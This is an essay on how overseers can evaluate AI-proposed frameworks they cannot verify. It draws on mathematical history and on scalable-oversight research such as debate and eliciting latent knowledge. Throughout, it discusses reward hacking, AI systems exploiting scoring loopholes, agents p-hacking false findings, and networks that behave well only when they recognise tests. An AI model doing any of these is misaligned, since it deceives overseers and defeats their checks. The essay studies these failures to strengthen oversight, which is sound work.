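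Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques, and limits of up to 150 words worked. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew so long that the judge, which was biased towards long texts, sided with the critic almost every time. They acknowledge that a limit can keep a critic from making a subtle point clearly. That would be a serious drawback when debating a new framework, since few new concepts can be explained in 150 words. The judge in this experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it probably had the concepts it needed.

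A more relevant experiment would use judges who lack a concept that experts have. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a general design for such tests, called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to match experts' judgement with an AI system's help. The judges could be students who have not learned about complex numbers or infinitesimals. AI systems would debate several frameworks in front of them, some sound and some with a flaw that experts had planted. The experts could then count how often the students accepted a flawed framework and check whether debate made this less common.

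### Asking a model what it knows

If a model knows something that it cannot put into an argument, people might try to extract the knowledge directly. Paul Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault, while the diamond's owner sees only a camera image. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the image would look normal, but the AI system might know that the diamond was gone. The owner therefore trains a second program, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI system's internal state.

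The owner can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the AI system knows, while the other predicts what a person looking at the image would believe. They give different answers only when people are mistaken, and in those cases the owner has no correct answers to train on.

Translation is harder still if the AI system doesn't use the owner's concepts. Suppose someone in the sixteenth century could ask a modern zoologist whether a whale is a fish. The questioner counts most large animals that swim in the sea as fish, so "yes" would be correct by that standard, but the zoologist's own answer would be "no". The more helpful answer depends on whether the questioner wants to know where whales live or how they breathe. An overseer who asks whether a network is deceptive may have the same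 problem, because the AI system might distinguish several processes, each of which people would call deceptive only in some circumstances. Asking what the network will do, such as whether it will give its operators false reports, would be safer.

Researchers have had some success in finding knowledge inside models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites work in which a simple calculation on a model's internal numbers predicted whether a statement was true, sometimes even when the model's own answer was false. Others interpret such findings differently. Researchers can confirm these predictions only for statements whose truth they can establish in some other way, so success on those statements doesn't show what the calculation would detect where people are mistaken or lack the concept.

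### Modelling what the judge believes

Lang and Forré start from the judge's mistakes instead. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and gave it positive feedback for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers believed it had grasped the ball. If the developers had known what the viewers believed, they could have interpreted the feedback as approval of grasping.

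In Lang and Forré's model, a rating depends on the features that the judge believes are present. Each feature has a value for the judge, and the rating is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature seems to be present. The developers know the ratings and the beliefs, and have to work out the values. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a reviewer rates computer programs and cares only about whether they work and whether they have a security flaw:

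| Program | What the reviewer believes | What is true | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | 5 |
| 2 | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −3 |
| 3 | Works | Works, has a flaw | 5 |

The first rating shows that a program earns 5 for working, so the second shows that a flaw is worth −8. The reviewer missed the flaw in the third program, but the developers can calculate that the program deserved 5 − 8 = −3. Without the second program, the ratings would fit any value for a flaw, even a large positive one, and an AI system trained on them could learn to add flaws.

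The judge's beliefs therefore have to cover the features that matter. The developers must be able to express the true features of anything the AI system might do by adding and subtracting multiples of the judge's beliefs about the examples. Lang and Forré prove that the developers can then work out how the judge would value any behaviour if the judge understood it fully. If the developers know nothing in advance about the judge's values, they cannot be sure of the result without this condition. The condition allows the judge to miss a feature often, as long as the judge sometimes recognises it.

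A judge who has no concept of a feature never believes that it is present, so more ratings from that judge will not reveal the feature's value. If a network in Proposal C could fail in a way that nobody has a concept for, the ratings would not rule out placing a high value on that failure. If the overseer knew from another source that the failure mattered only because it led to injuries, and the judge recognised injuries, the overseer could work out the failure's value from the value of injuries. But establishing that link could be as hard as establishing C itself.

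In practice, nobody has a complete list of a person's concepts and beliefs. Lang and Forré propose that future experiments use an AI model's internal features instead, assuming that a simple translation can turn these into human concepts. To imitate the judge's beliefs, developers could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. Lang and Forré prove that such a substitute can remove all doubt about the judge's values only if the judge's actual beliefs could too, so it would not supply a concept the judge lacks.

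### Trusting the process

An overseer who cannot evaluate a theory directly may still have evidence about the system that proposed it. Carlsmith treats this mainly as a question of generalisation, or how a system that behaves well where people can check its work will behave where they can't. Developers would train the system on some problems with checkable answers and test it on others. They would study how its behaviour changes as checking gets harder, and examine its internal workings for signs that it is misleading them. If the results were good, they would rely on it for questions they could not check.

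If a system answers a thousand randomly chosen questions without an error, people can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 0.3% of similar questions wrong. This calculation assumes that future questions come from the same source, so it gives no limit on the error rate for a different kind of question, such as whether a new concept of safety is the right one.

Some evidence suggests that good behaviour carries over. Kenton and colleagues trained a model with a critic, and it did well on problems it had not seen. They also found that a model's rewards dropped less on new problems when it had trained with an AI judge than when it had trained on the correct answers. Jacob Pfau, replying to Barnes, thought that experience with current models already gives people good reason to expect usable answers to looser questions.

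However, bad behaviour can generalise too. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which learn to exploit their rewards can become more broadly misaligned. Kenton and colleagues drew their test problems at random from the same collection as their training problems, so their results cannot show whether good behaviour would carry over from mathematics to conceptual research. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply where no program can check the answer.

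The overseer of Proposal C could narrow the gap by asking the same system for theories of failures that engineers can stage, and withholding the experimental results until it has made its predictions. If those predictions were correct for many kinds of failure, C would deserve more trust, though its most important claim would still be untested.

Accepting C can also involve circular reasoning. If the system that proposed C is the same kind of network that C is supposed to certify, an overseer who accepts C because the system seems trustworthy has already assumed much of what C was meant to establish. It would be better to get the theory from a weaker system that people can check more thoroughly. Carlsmith similarly proposes starting safety research in general with AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, because these should be easier to make safe than much more capable ones.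 A weaker system might not find a theory as good as C, but the overseer would have better grounds for trusting the one it found.

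## Using a framework without believing it

An overseer who has reason to trust the source of Proposal C may still be unsure whether the theory is true. Without believing it, they can explore it by working out and testing its consequences while no decision depends on it. They can also accept it for a purpose without believing it, which means letting certain decisions depend on it. Engineers, for example, design bridges with Newton's mechanics, although physicists have known for a century that it is not exactly true.

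### Acceptance and belief

Bas van Fraassen made this separation central to his account of science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He called a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his view that accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate." A chemist who accepts atomic theory in this sense can use atoms to calculate and to explain reactions without believing that they exist.

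Critics have questioned whether acceptance differs from belief. McMullin (2003), in *Van Fraassen's Unappreciated Realism*, finds ambiguities in van Fraassen's key terms, including "acceptance". Paul Horwich argued in 1991 that believing a theory consists in being disposed to use it to predict, explain and plan. If so, a chemist who does all this with atomic theory already believes it, even if they deny it. Horwich's argument is convincing when someone would use a theory for every purpose, but it doesn't apply to the bridge engineer, who wouldn't use Newton's mechanics to correct the clocks on navigation satellites. An overseer who claims to accept a framework without believing it should therefore be able to name a purpose for which they wouldn't use it.

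Van Fraassen's distinction does little to reduce what the overseer of C must believe. Empirical adequacy covers everything observable, including events nobody has observed yet. A network attacking its operators would be observable, so accepting C in his sense means believing that no network with the property will ever do this. The overseer could remain agnostic only about the hidden processes that C describes.

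The separation between using a framework and believing it is more useful in mathematics. Someone can use a large cardinal axiom and believe only its consequences about whole numbers. Steel found this attitude strained, but it commits an overseer to less than believing the axiom itself would.

### Theorems with an "if"

Number theorists have long used claims they could not prove. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they proved hundreds of theorems beginning "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Such a theorem is correct whether or not the hypothesis is true, because its proof only has to show that the conclusion follows from the hypothesis.

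The Mertens conjecture is an example of a hypothesis that failed. It concerns the whole numbers up to n that have no repeated prime factor, and a total that adds 1 for each with an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 for each with an odd number. The conjecture was that this total lies between −√n and √n for every n above 1. Mathematicians had extensive numerical evidence for it and knew that it would imply the Riemann hypothesis. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it. The theorem that the conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis remained correct, but it could no longer lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

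It matters exactly what a conditional result assumes. Euler listed 65 numbers that cannot be written as ab + bc + ca with three different positive whole numbers. The number 11 is not on the list, because it is 1×2 + 2×3 + 1×3. In 1973 Peter Weinberger proved that the list is complete if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. His proof used the hypothesis only for functions that Alpöge's proof covers, so his result now holds without assuming it.

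Christopher Hooley's theorem of 1967 still depends on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The decimal for 1/7 repeats after six digits, the most possible for 7. Hooley proved, assuming the hypothesis, that for infinitely many primes p the decimal for 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits. But he needed the hypothesis for a broader family of functions, which Alpöge expects his method to reach but has not yet covered. Anyone whose notes said only "assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis" could not have distinguished these two cases.

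### Finding the axioms a theorem needs

A conditional theorem shows that an assumption is enough to prove a result, but a weaker assumption might also be enough. In reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s and Stephen Simpson developed, logicians look for the axioms a theorem needs. They choose a weak base theory and prove the theorem from it plus some axiom. They then try to prove the axiom from the base theory plus the theorem. If they succeed, anyone who accepts the base theory and the theorem must also accept the axiom.

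Zermelo's well-ordering theorem is an older example of such a reversal. He proved it from the axiom of choice. The axiom also follows from the theorem, because one can put all the members of a collection of sets in a single well-ordering and pick the first member of each set.

The usual base theory in reverse mathematics guarantees, roughly, only those sets of numbers that a computer could calculate. It cannot prove that every increasing sequence of real numbers with an upper bound has a limit. To see why, suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let the nth term of a sequence be the sum of 1/2ᵏ over every program k, up to the nth, that stops within n steps. The terms never decrease and never exceed 1. Anyone who knew the limit of this sequence could find out whether program k ever stops by going far enough along the sequence, at least to the kth term, that the remaining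 distance to the limit is less than 1/2ᵏ. If program k has not stopped by then, it never will, because stopping later would add 1/2ᵏ and carry the sequence past its limit. Turing proved that no computer can calculate which programs stop, so no computer can calculate the limit either.

The overseer of Proposal A could ask for this analysis of the results people want to use. If a result needs only a weak consequence of A's axiom, people could later give up the axiom and keep the result, as long as they still accepted that consequence. They would also have to give up any result that implies the axiom.

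### Fermat's Last Theorem and universes

Mathematicians do not always state their assumptions. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry using universes, sets so large that the ordinary operations of set theory, applied to their members, never produce anything outside them. He assumed that every set belongs to some universe. An uncountable universe exists exactly when an inaccessible cardinal does, so ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove that there is one.

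In *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?*, McLarty (2010) traces citations in Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem back to this assumption. At a step that he called the turning point of the whole proof, Wiles cites a paper by Barry Mazur. That paper cites a 1961 volume by Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné, whose general theorems use structures that Grothendieck justified by universes. McLarty therefore says that the published proof uses universes "in fact", but he thought the theorem almost certainly did not need them "in principle".

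Specialists had argued about this for years on a mailing list. Shipman (1999), in *Another gap in Wiles's proof?*, leafed through a standard book on the proof and found no statement that its results depended on universes. When others assured him that one could always remove them, he asked where anyone had proved this. The question was reasonable because adding universes to ZFC is not conservative for statements like Fermat's Last Theorem, so a theorem proved with them might not follow from ZFC alone.

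An expert quoted in *FLT and ZFC, again* thought the worry was misplaced. Grothendieck chose the most general setting for convenience, since he did not know which cases would matter later. A writer in *EFA/PA correspondence as to FLT (fwd)* compared the citations to a paper that says "let B be any basis" of some simple space. The theorem that every space has a basis requires the axiom of choice, but only a pedant would say that this paper uses the axiom, since its author could write down a basis.

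The experts were right about Fermat's Last Theorem. McLarty reports that they knew how to rewrite any particular application without universes, though the resulting theory would be much clumsier, but in 2010 nobody had published such a rewriting or a general theorem that it always works. *Weak Set Theory for Grothendieck's Number Theory* (McLarty 2011) then gave Grothendieck's methods a foundation in a weak fragment of ZFC. *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023) credits McLarty with removing the appearance that the proof needs anything stronger. For the sixteen years between Wiles's proof and McLarty's 2011 paper, number theorists relied on experts' confidence that the assumption was removable. That was a reasonable risk, because the theorem would be true as long as ZFC with universes was consistent.

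Formal proof has made some hidden assumptions easier to find. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes the Lean proof that an Anthropic model completed in 11 days, and raises the prospect of learning exactly what number theorists assume when they cite results "known to the experts". Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. But that does not show that the proof avoids universes, because Lean's logic has a built-in hierarchy of universes that never appears in a list of declared axioms. An overseer's record should therefore include the assumptions of the proof checker's logic.

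### How confident is confident enough

How much confidence an overseer needs depends on what they would gain or lose. Suppose that relying on a framework brings a gain G if the framework is sound and a loss L if it is not, compared with the best alternative. If the overseer's credence that it is sound is p, the average result of relying on it is

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

This is positive only when p is greater than L/(L + G). With L = 99 and G = 1, the bar is 99%. An overseer whose credence reached 91% after ten successful predictions would lose 0.91 − 0.09 × 99 = −8 on average, eight times what a sound framework would bring. The same credence is ample for other uses, as these invented figures for Proposal C show:

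| Use | Gain | Loss | Bar | Is 91% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for ideas to test | 1 | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Choosing which networks to test first | 1 | 4 | 80% | Yes |
| Removing human approval of a network's actions | 1 | 99 | 99% | No |

The overseer can clear the last bar by raising the credence or reducing the loss. Under the generous assumptions that gave 91%, four more successes would raise the credence to 99.4%. An independent safeguard that stopped nine failures in ten and had no drawbacks would cut the average loss to 9.9 and lower the bar to about 91%, roughly the overseer's current credence. Adding the safeguard may be more dependable, because it does not require the overseer to have reasoned correctly about C.

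Overseers can also be wrong about their own calculations. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the reasoning behind the credence is mistaken, in which case the framework is as likely to be unsound as sound. Even if the calculation gives 100%, the overall credence is only 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. More tests of the same kind could never raise it above the bar.

The relevant credence is in the consequences people will use. An overseer might think Proposal A's axiom is 60% likely to be true but 99.9% likely to be consistent with ZFC. Someone who uses the axiom only to show that certain equations have no whole-number solutions can rely on the higher figure.

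### Keeping a record

An overseer who relies on a framework provisionally needs a record of the exact assumption, what depends on it, what would count against it and how to withdraw it. The checks of the Riemann proof are a good model for recording the assumption and what depends on it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to the exact theorems, a scan of the source files for unproved assumptions, the result of each check and a dated log that includes the problems he met. He also published the scripts so others could repeat the work. His draft explanation for human readers reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses that it does not prove outright, and lists what remains to be written. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in fourteen parts and marks which deductions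 Lean has checked, with the hardest estimate assumed as an explicit hypothesis.

Neither record needs a plan for withdrawal, because the formal proof is complete. Proposal C does. If an operator relied on it to remove human approval of some actions, an entry might read:

| Part of the record | Entry for Proposal C |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Networks with the property, as measured by version 2 of the procedure, do not attack their operators |
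| What depends on it | Network 14 may change its own server settings without approval; two of its five human monitors have moved to other work |
| What would count against it | A network with the property attacks its operators in a simulation, or two laboratories get different measurements for the same network |
| How to withdraw it | Restore approval within an hour, reverse the changes to the settings and recall the two monitors |

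The overseer should write the third entry before using the theory, since people who already depend on a framework have a motive to explain away bad results. The second entry is the hardest to keep complete. Xena reports that OpenAI retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error. Retracting a paper does not identify the later work that relied on it. In Lean, someone can delete a declared axiom from a copy of the library and see which theorems fail. An operator can do something similar by running the network for a week as if C had been withdrawn. This would also expose unrecorded practical dependence, such as monitors who have forgotten how to do the job without C.

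### When withdrawal becomes impracticable

A critic could object that keeping a record will not stop people from coming to depend on a framework so heavily that they cannot give it up. Yates says that whole areas of number theory, and many careers, have rested on the Riemann hypothesis without a proof. Van der Waerden restored the axiom of choice to his textbook because algebraists protested. Mathematicians kept using universes in print long after they knew how to avoid them, because avoiding them was so inconvenient.

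These cases support the objection, but none involved an assumption that people had found to be false. A contradiction would have given algebraists a much stronger reason to give up the axiom of choice than its critics' discomfort did. Giving it up would have lost them theorems, whereas an operator that had dismissed its monitors might be unable to control a network safely.

Growing dependence raises L, so the rule for reliance can account for it. If the gain stays at 1, a credence of 91% justifies reliance only while the loss is below about 10. An overseer who accepted C when the loss was 4 would have to stop relying on it, or find better evidence, once further uses had raised the loss to 11. New uses also bring new gains, and if gains and losses grow in proportion, the required credence stays the same. But losses can grow faster, because one flaw in C could make every network that relies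 on it fail at once, and because people gradually lose the alternatives they could fall back on.

The overseer could therefore limit how many networks rely on C, make each permission expire unless someone renews it, and pay to keep the old procedure working. This upkeep reduces G, and a company under pressure may want to cut it first. If the operator cannot complete a trial withdrawal, the overseer should stop calling the acceptance provisional and set L to the loss from being unable to return to the old procedure.

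## Whether the mathematical precedent applies to AI proposals

Using a framework provisionally gives an overseer time to find out whether it is sound. Mathematicians had plenty of time with complex numbers, infinitesimals and the axiom of choice, and each time they ended up with something they could rely on. One might hope that the overseers of AI systems can do the same. The argument for this has four premises:

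1. Mathematicians came to accept sound frameworks that they could not verify at first.
2. They did so by looking at consistency, checkable consequences and fruitfulness.
3. Overseers can apply the same tests to frameworks that AI systems propose.
4. AI proposals resemble human ones in the respects that matter.

If all four premises are true, overseers can judge a proposal even when existing frameworks cannot check it. The last premise is the weakest, because an AI system can search thousands of candidates for one that passes the tests.

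### Hubinger's version

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a broader version of the argument in 2026. Scalable oversight has to get AI systems to give true answers that no human knows or can verify. Hubinger pointed out that scientists have been arriving at truths nobody knew before for centuries, and he listed four mechanisms that might explain how. Each has a counterpart in training AI models:

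| Mechanism | In science | In training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | An idea solves a practical problem or predicts an experiment | Reward the model for results that people can check |
| Peer review | Researchers judge each other's work | Reward the model for satisfying a judge, as in debate |
| Good-faith work | People who care about a problem spend years on it and share what they find | Let the model think for a long time, then train it on what it worked out |
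| Markets | Investors back an idea before anyone knows whether it works | Train a model to forecast, and reward ideas that change its forecasts |

Hubinger had little faith in peer review because researchers in several fields had learned to get results published that others could not reproduce. He thought most good science came from people acting in good faith. One reader with research experience agreed, having seen colleagues become less honest over the years. They never wrote anything literally false, but they oversold their results and left out awkward details, such as having chosen a chemical because it was cheap.

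Another reader asked how the mechanisms would work in philosophy. Philosophers rarely have outcomes to reward or bet on, and Hubinger distrusted peer review. That leaves good-faith work, which requires an AI system that is already trustworthy and good at philosophy, but an overseer can't assume a system is trustworthy while trying to find out whether it is.

A commenter who studies markets for AI-produced mathematics suggested that a few testable claims might be enough to correct a shared error. AI agents that reward each other for good arguments could all adopt the same false assumption. If experiments tested some of their claims and the results affected their rewards, relying on that assumption should start to earn them less. The commenter had not yet tried this.

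The idea depends on the agents not knowing which claims people will test. Suppose a false claim earns an agent a reward of 1 if nobody tests it, and people test one claim in twenty at random. A penalty above 19 makes false claims unprofitable on average, because at 19 the expected penalty (19 × 1/20) equals the expected reward (1 × 19/20). But if the agent knows that nobody can test a certain claim, no penalty is large enough. This applies to the most important claim in Proposal C, which is about circumstances that nobody can stage.

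### What the record leaves out

Histories of mathematics mostly describe frameworks that survived. They can show that sound frameworks pass the tests, but an overseer needs to know what share of the frameworks that pass are sound. Suppose people proposed 20 sound frameworks and 80 unsound ones, and all the sound ones and a quarter of the unsound ones passed. Half of the 40 that passed would be unsound. If historians left out the unsound ones, passing would seem to guarantee soundness.

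Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview, about a failure from astronomy that people still remember. In the 1770s Johann Bode promoted a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. Take the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, add 4 to each and divide by 10. With the Earth's distance as 1, this gives

0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.6, 2.8, 5.2, 10.0, 19.6, 38.8.

The rule fitted the six known planets but left a gap at 2.8. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres in the gap. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune at 30.1, far from the rule's prediction of 38.8. Tao calls the rule a numerical fluke, even though it matched two discoveries that Bode could not have fitted it to.

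Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, was also based on data from six planets, and it turned out to be right. Tao says Kepler was lucky to find it from so few data points.

The tests can also reject a better theory. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre but kept circular orbits, so his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's system, which astronomers had been adjusting for over a thousand years. An overseer comparing the two on accuracy in 1550 would have chosen Ptolemy's. The Sun-centred system became more accurate only when Kepler replaced the circular orbits with ellipses.

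The first premise is therefore true but insufficient. Mathematicians did come to accept sound frameworks, but an overseer cannot infer from this how often the same tests approve bad frameworks or reject good ones.

### Time and independent users

Weatherall and Wolfson give some support to the second premise. They observe that mathematicians hardly ever settle a dispute by formalising the argument. Mathematicians want to be sure that standard methods will not produce a counterexample, that assuming the result will not lead to a contradiction, and that later applications will be reliable. These requirements resemble the tests of consistency and checkable consequences.

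Tao (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Math 2.0* that mathematicians broadly agree about what counts as a correct proof but may disagree about what is fruitful. The economist Robin Hanson ran into this problem when he proposed rewarding people who fill important gaps in mathematical understanding, even where an AI system has already proved the theorems. He withdrew the idea within hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes his reason, that mathematics is organised around evaluating proofs and "hasn't developed many ways to agree on other stuff."

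Mathematicians mostly waited to see whether a new framework proved fruitful. Tao told Patel that whether an idea proves fruitful depends partly on who adopts it. Base ten is useful because everyone uses it, and nothing else about the number ten is special. An overseer who encourages people to adopt an AI system's framework may therefore create some of the success that later seems to justify it.

Decades of use also gave many people with different purposes a chance to notice a flaw. A company could run thousands of copies of a model for a week and describe the result as centuries of use, but the copies would tend to miss the same things. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. All ten will miss it about six times in a million if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they are copies that always make the same mistakes.

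Human reviewers can lack independence too. DeMillo and Lipton object to the reported screening of some of OpenAI's papers by experts in advance, because hand-picked referees know where a paper came from and what verdict the company expects. The objection is fair, but it matters less for a theorem that Lean has checked than for an opinion about whether a definition is worth having.

### Testing at the pace of AI

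Overseers may not have time to apply even good tests. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI published 722 papers on 6 October and withdrew the three affected by the sign error the next day. Tao told Patel that scientists can debate a single paper and agree within a few years, but this does not work when people generate a thousand theories a day.

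AI systems can also help with the testing. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI agents traced claims through a research project's records and repeated its analyses. Scientists working with these agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. Finding mistakes in data analysis is easier than judging a new framework, but an overseer could use such agents to check whether a framework's stated consequences are true.

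Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive, of which 10 are sound, and experts have time to examine 20. An AI filter that keeps 90% of the sound proposals and 1% of the unsound ones would leave about 9 sound and 10 unsound, so the experts could examine them all. With a filter this good, the third premise would still hold at the faster pace.

The filter may get worse, however. If the systems that write the proposals learn what gets through, and 20% of the unsound ones then pass, about 198 unsound proposals would reach the experts along with the 9 sound ones. Only one in 23 would be sound, and the experts could examine fewer than a tenth of the proposals they received.

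### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began in 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the general version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Tao applies the law to mathematics. Mathematicians want to solve problems, develop theories, train students and understand the world. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, because someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique that others could learn and reuse. Counting solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of overall progress. When people pursue one goal too hard, progress on it may no longer bring progress on the others.

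Tao gives two reasons to expect this from AI. Generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is meant to measure. AI companies also have financial reasons to pursue results that are easy to demonstrate and quote.

The tests for frameworks could fail in the same way. When a person proposed a framework with many confirmed consequences, it usually had a coherent idea behind it, because people had no practical way to find so many consequences without one. An AI system rewarded for confirmed consequences might find a way to produce them without a coherent idea.

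Something similar has already happened with simpler tests. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps those that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the system sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. One type of loophole came from checking a condition such as positivity only at selected points. For example, suppose a function must be positive for every x but is checked only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

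Training can make this worse by encouraging reward hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites AI judges that accepted meaningless symbols or stock phrases that often introduce a careful argument. Overseers who trained a system on their verdicts about frameworks would similarly reward it for any bad framework they approved.

People also seek approval, and Hubinger's readers had seen it distort their colleagues' papers. AI therefore differs from people in degree here, but other safeguards also work less well with AI. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell" before they check the steps, and they increasingly rely on this because careful checking takes so long. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports systematic differences between AI-written and human proofs, so instincts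 developed on human work may mislead mathematicians.

Human proposers can also change their minds. In 2011 Edward Nelson, who had earlier given axioms for infinitesimals, announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. When others pointed out a subtle flaw, he agreed and withdrew the claim. An AI trained with rewards for acceptance might instead learn to revise the proof so that critics no longer notice the flaw.

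### Correcting for search

A system can produce misleading evidence without any training to please its judges, simply by trying enough candidates. Suppose a false framework has a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent tests. The chance that it passes all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If a system searches through 10,000 false candidates, about ten will pass:

10,000 / 1,024 ≈ 9.8.

Suppose the search also covered one sound framework, which was certain to pass. An overseer who receives one of the survivors at random has a 9% chance of getting the sound one. In the earlier calculation, the same ten successes raised a 1% chance to 91%. The tests are equally strong in both cases, but a candidate from this search had only a 1 in 10,001 chance of being sound before testing.

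An overseer who knows the number of candidates can compensate for the search by running more tests, adding one each time the number of false candidates doubles. For 10,000 candidates, 14 extra tests are enough, because with 24 tests in total, the chance that any false candidate survives is at most 10,000/2²⁴, or about 1 in 1,700.

Developers often do not disclose how many attempts they made, as Tao complains. OpenAI did give a figure for its October papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The number of failed attempts hardly matters for a theorem with a complete Lean proof and a faithful statement, because the checker examines every step and almost no false theorem can pass, however many the system tries. But it matters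 a great deal for a framework, because tests only sample the framework's consequences.

Researchers who analyse data have long had this problem, and AI agents have made it worse. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling finding. A standard statistical test should give a false positive on such data about 5% of the time. The agents reported an effect between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model.

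Analysts' time used to limit searches of this kind. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that agents have removed this limit, and that some recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days. The paper's team now audits completed sessions for such advice.

### Tests set after the proposal

An overseer who cannot count the candidates can choose new tests after the system has committed itself to one. The system could not have used those tests to select its proposal, so a false framework again has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them. Continuing the example, with every survivor of the search facing the new tests:

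| Stage | False candidates left | Sound candidates left | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| After ten tests used in the search | about 9.8 | 1 | 9% |
| After ten new tests | about 0.01 | 1 | 99% |

Gunsilius and colleagues note that fixing the whole analysis before anyone looks at the data would also remove the problem, but would limit what the agents can explore. The agents' own attempts to correct for multiple tests failed because the list of analyses they corrected for depended on what they had seen in the data.

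The results of the new tests need to be hard to predict. If the false frameworks that survived the search would pass each new test 90% of the time, passing ten new tests would raise the chance that a framework is sound only from 9% to about 23%. Testers should therefore choose consequences from parts of the framework that the earlier tests did not cover. They should also continue after two successes, since Bode's rule fit the orbits of Uranus and Ceres but failed for Neptune.

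The people who choose the tests should have no stake in the proposal, and they should not leave the choice to a copy of the system that made it. A copy might overlook the same weaknesses and so fail to test for them. Independent experts could check how demanding the tests are by adding unsound frameworks of their own without telling the testers which they are. If most of these pass, the 50% in the calculation is too optimistic.

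Repeated submissions can also let a false framework pass new tests by chance. If a system submits 1,000 false frameworks, and each has an even chance of passing each of ten new tests, about one will pass all ten. The overseer should log every submission and never reuse a test after revealing its result. A proposer acting in good faith would want to know which test failed so it could repair the framework, so the overseer could use some tests for feedback and keep others for the final decision.

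People can also reset an AI proposer and run it again, which is an advantage over a human one. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's results after the fact. They rerun the agent on parts of the data and measure how often it chooses the same analysis, both overall and when the result looks favourable. If it chooses the analysis 30% of the time overall but 60% of the time when the result looks favourable, a reported 3% probability of getting such a strong result by chance should be doubled to 6%. In one application, a model tried to limit its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

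The method works only if the agent's choices are reasonably stable. Nobody could test whether Frege would have made the same choices given different evidence, but the overseer of Proposal C could rerun the system that proposed it, starting each run with laboratory results from a different random half of the networks. If the system proposed C's property only when the results for that half happened to support it, the overseer should give those results less weight.

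### Where checks are expensive

These corrections suit mathematics because checking a consequence often takes little effort. Tao says mathematical problems are well suited to AI because people can verify solutions objectively, nobody has to run an experiment, and there is plenty of good data. He says AI does much worse at tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or lack data. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the related point that systems that search for whatever a checker accepts can only work in fields that have a checker. A strong record in mathematics is therefore limited evidence that the same system can produce a good theory of safety.

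With Proposal C, a search could go wrong in a way that new tests of the same type would not reveal. Suppose the system examined 10,000 properties of neural networks and chose the one that best predicted good behaviour in laboratory tests. A network that behaves well only when it recognises a test would have a perfect laboratory record, so the chosen property might be the ability to recognise tests. Such a network would also pass any new test it recognised, even if engineers invented the test after the proposal was fixed.

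A defender of the precedent could reply that overseers are better equipped than mathematicians were. Overseers have proof assistants and complete logs of a system's attempts, and they can rerun the system and assign thousands of AI agents to look for failures. Engineers might also learn to disguise tests so well that no network recognised them. The defender could add that an operator has to use some theory of safety, and that theories devised by people couldn't be tested in those circumstances either.

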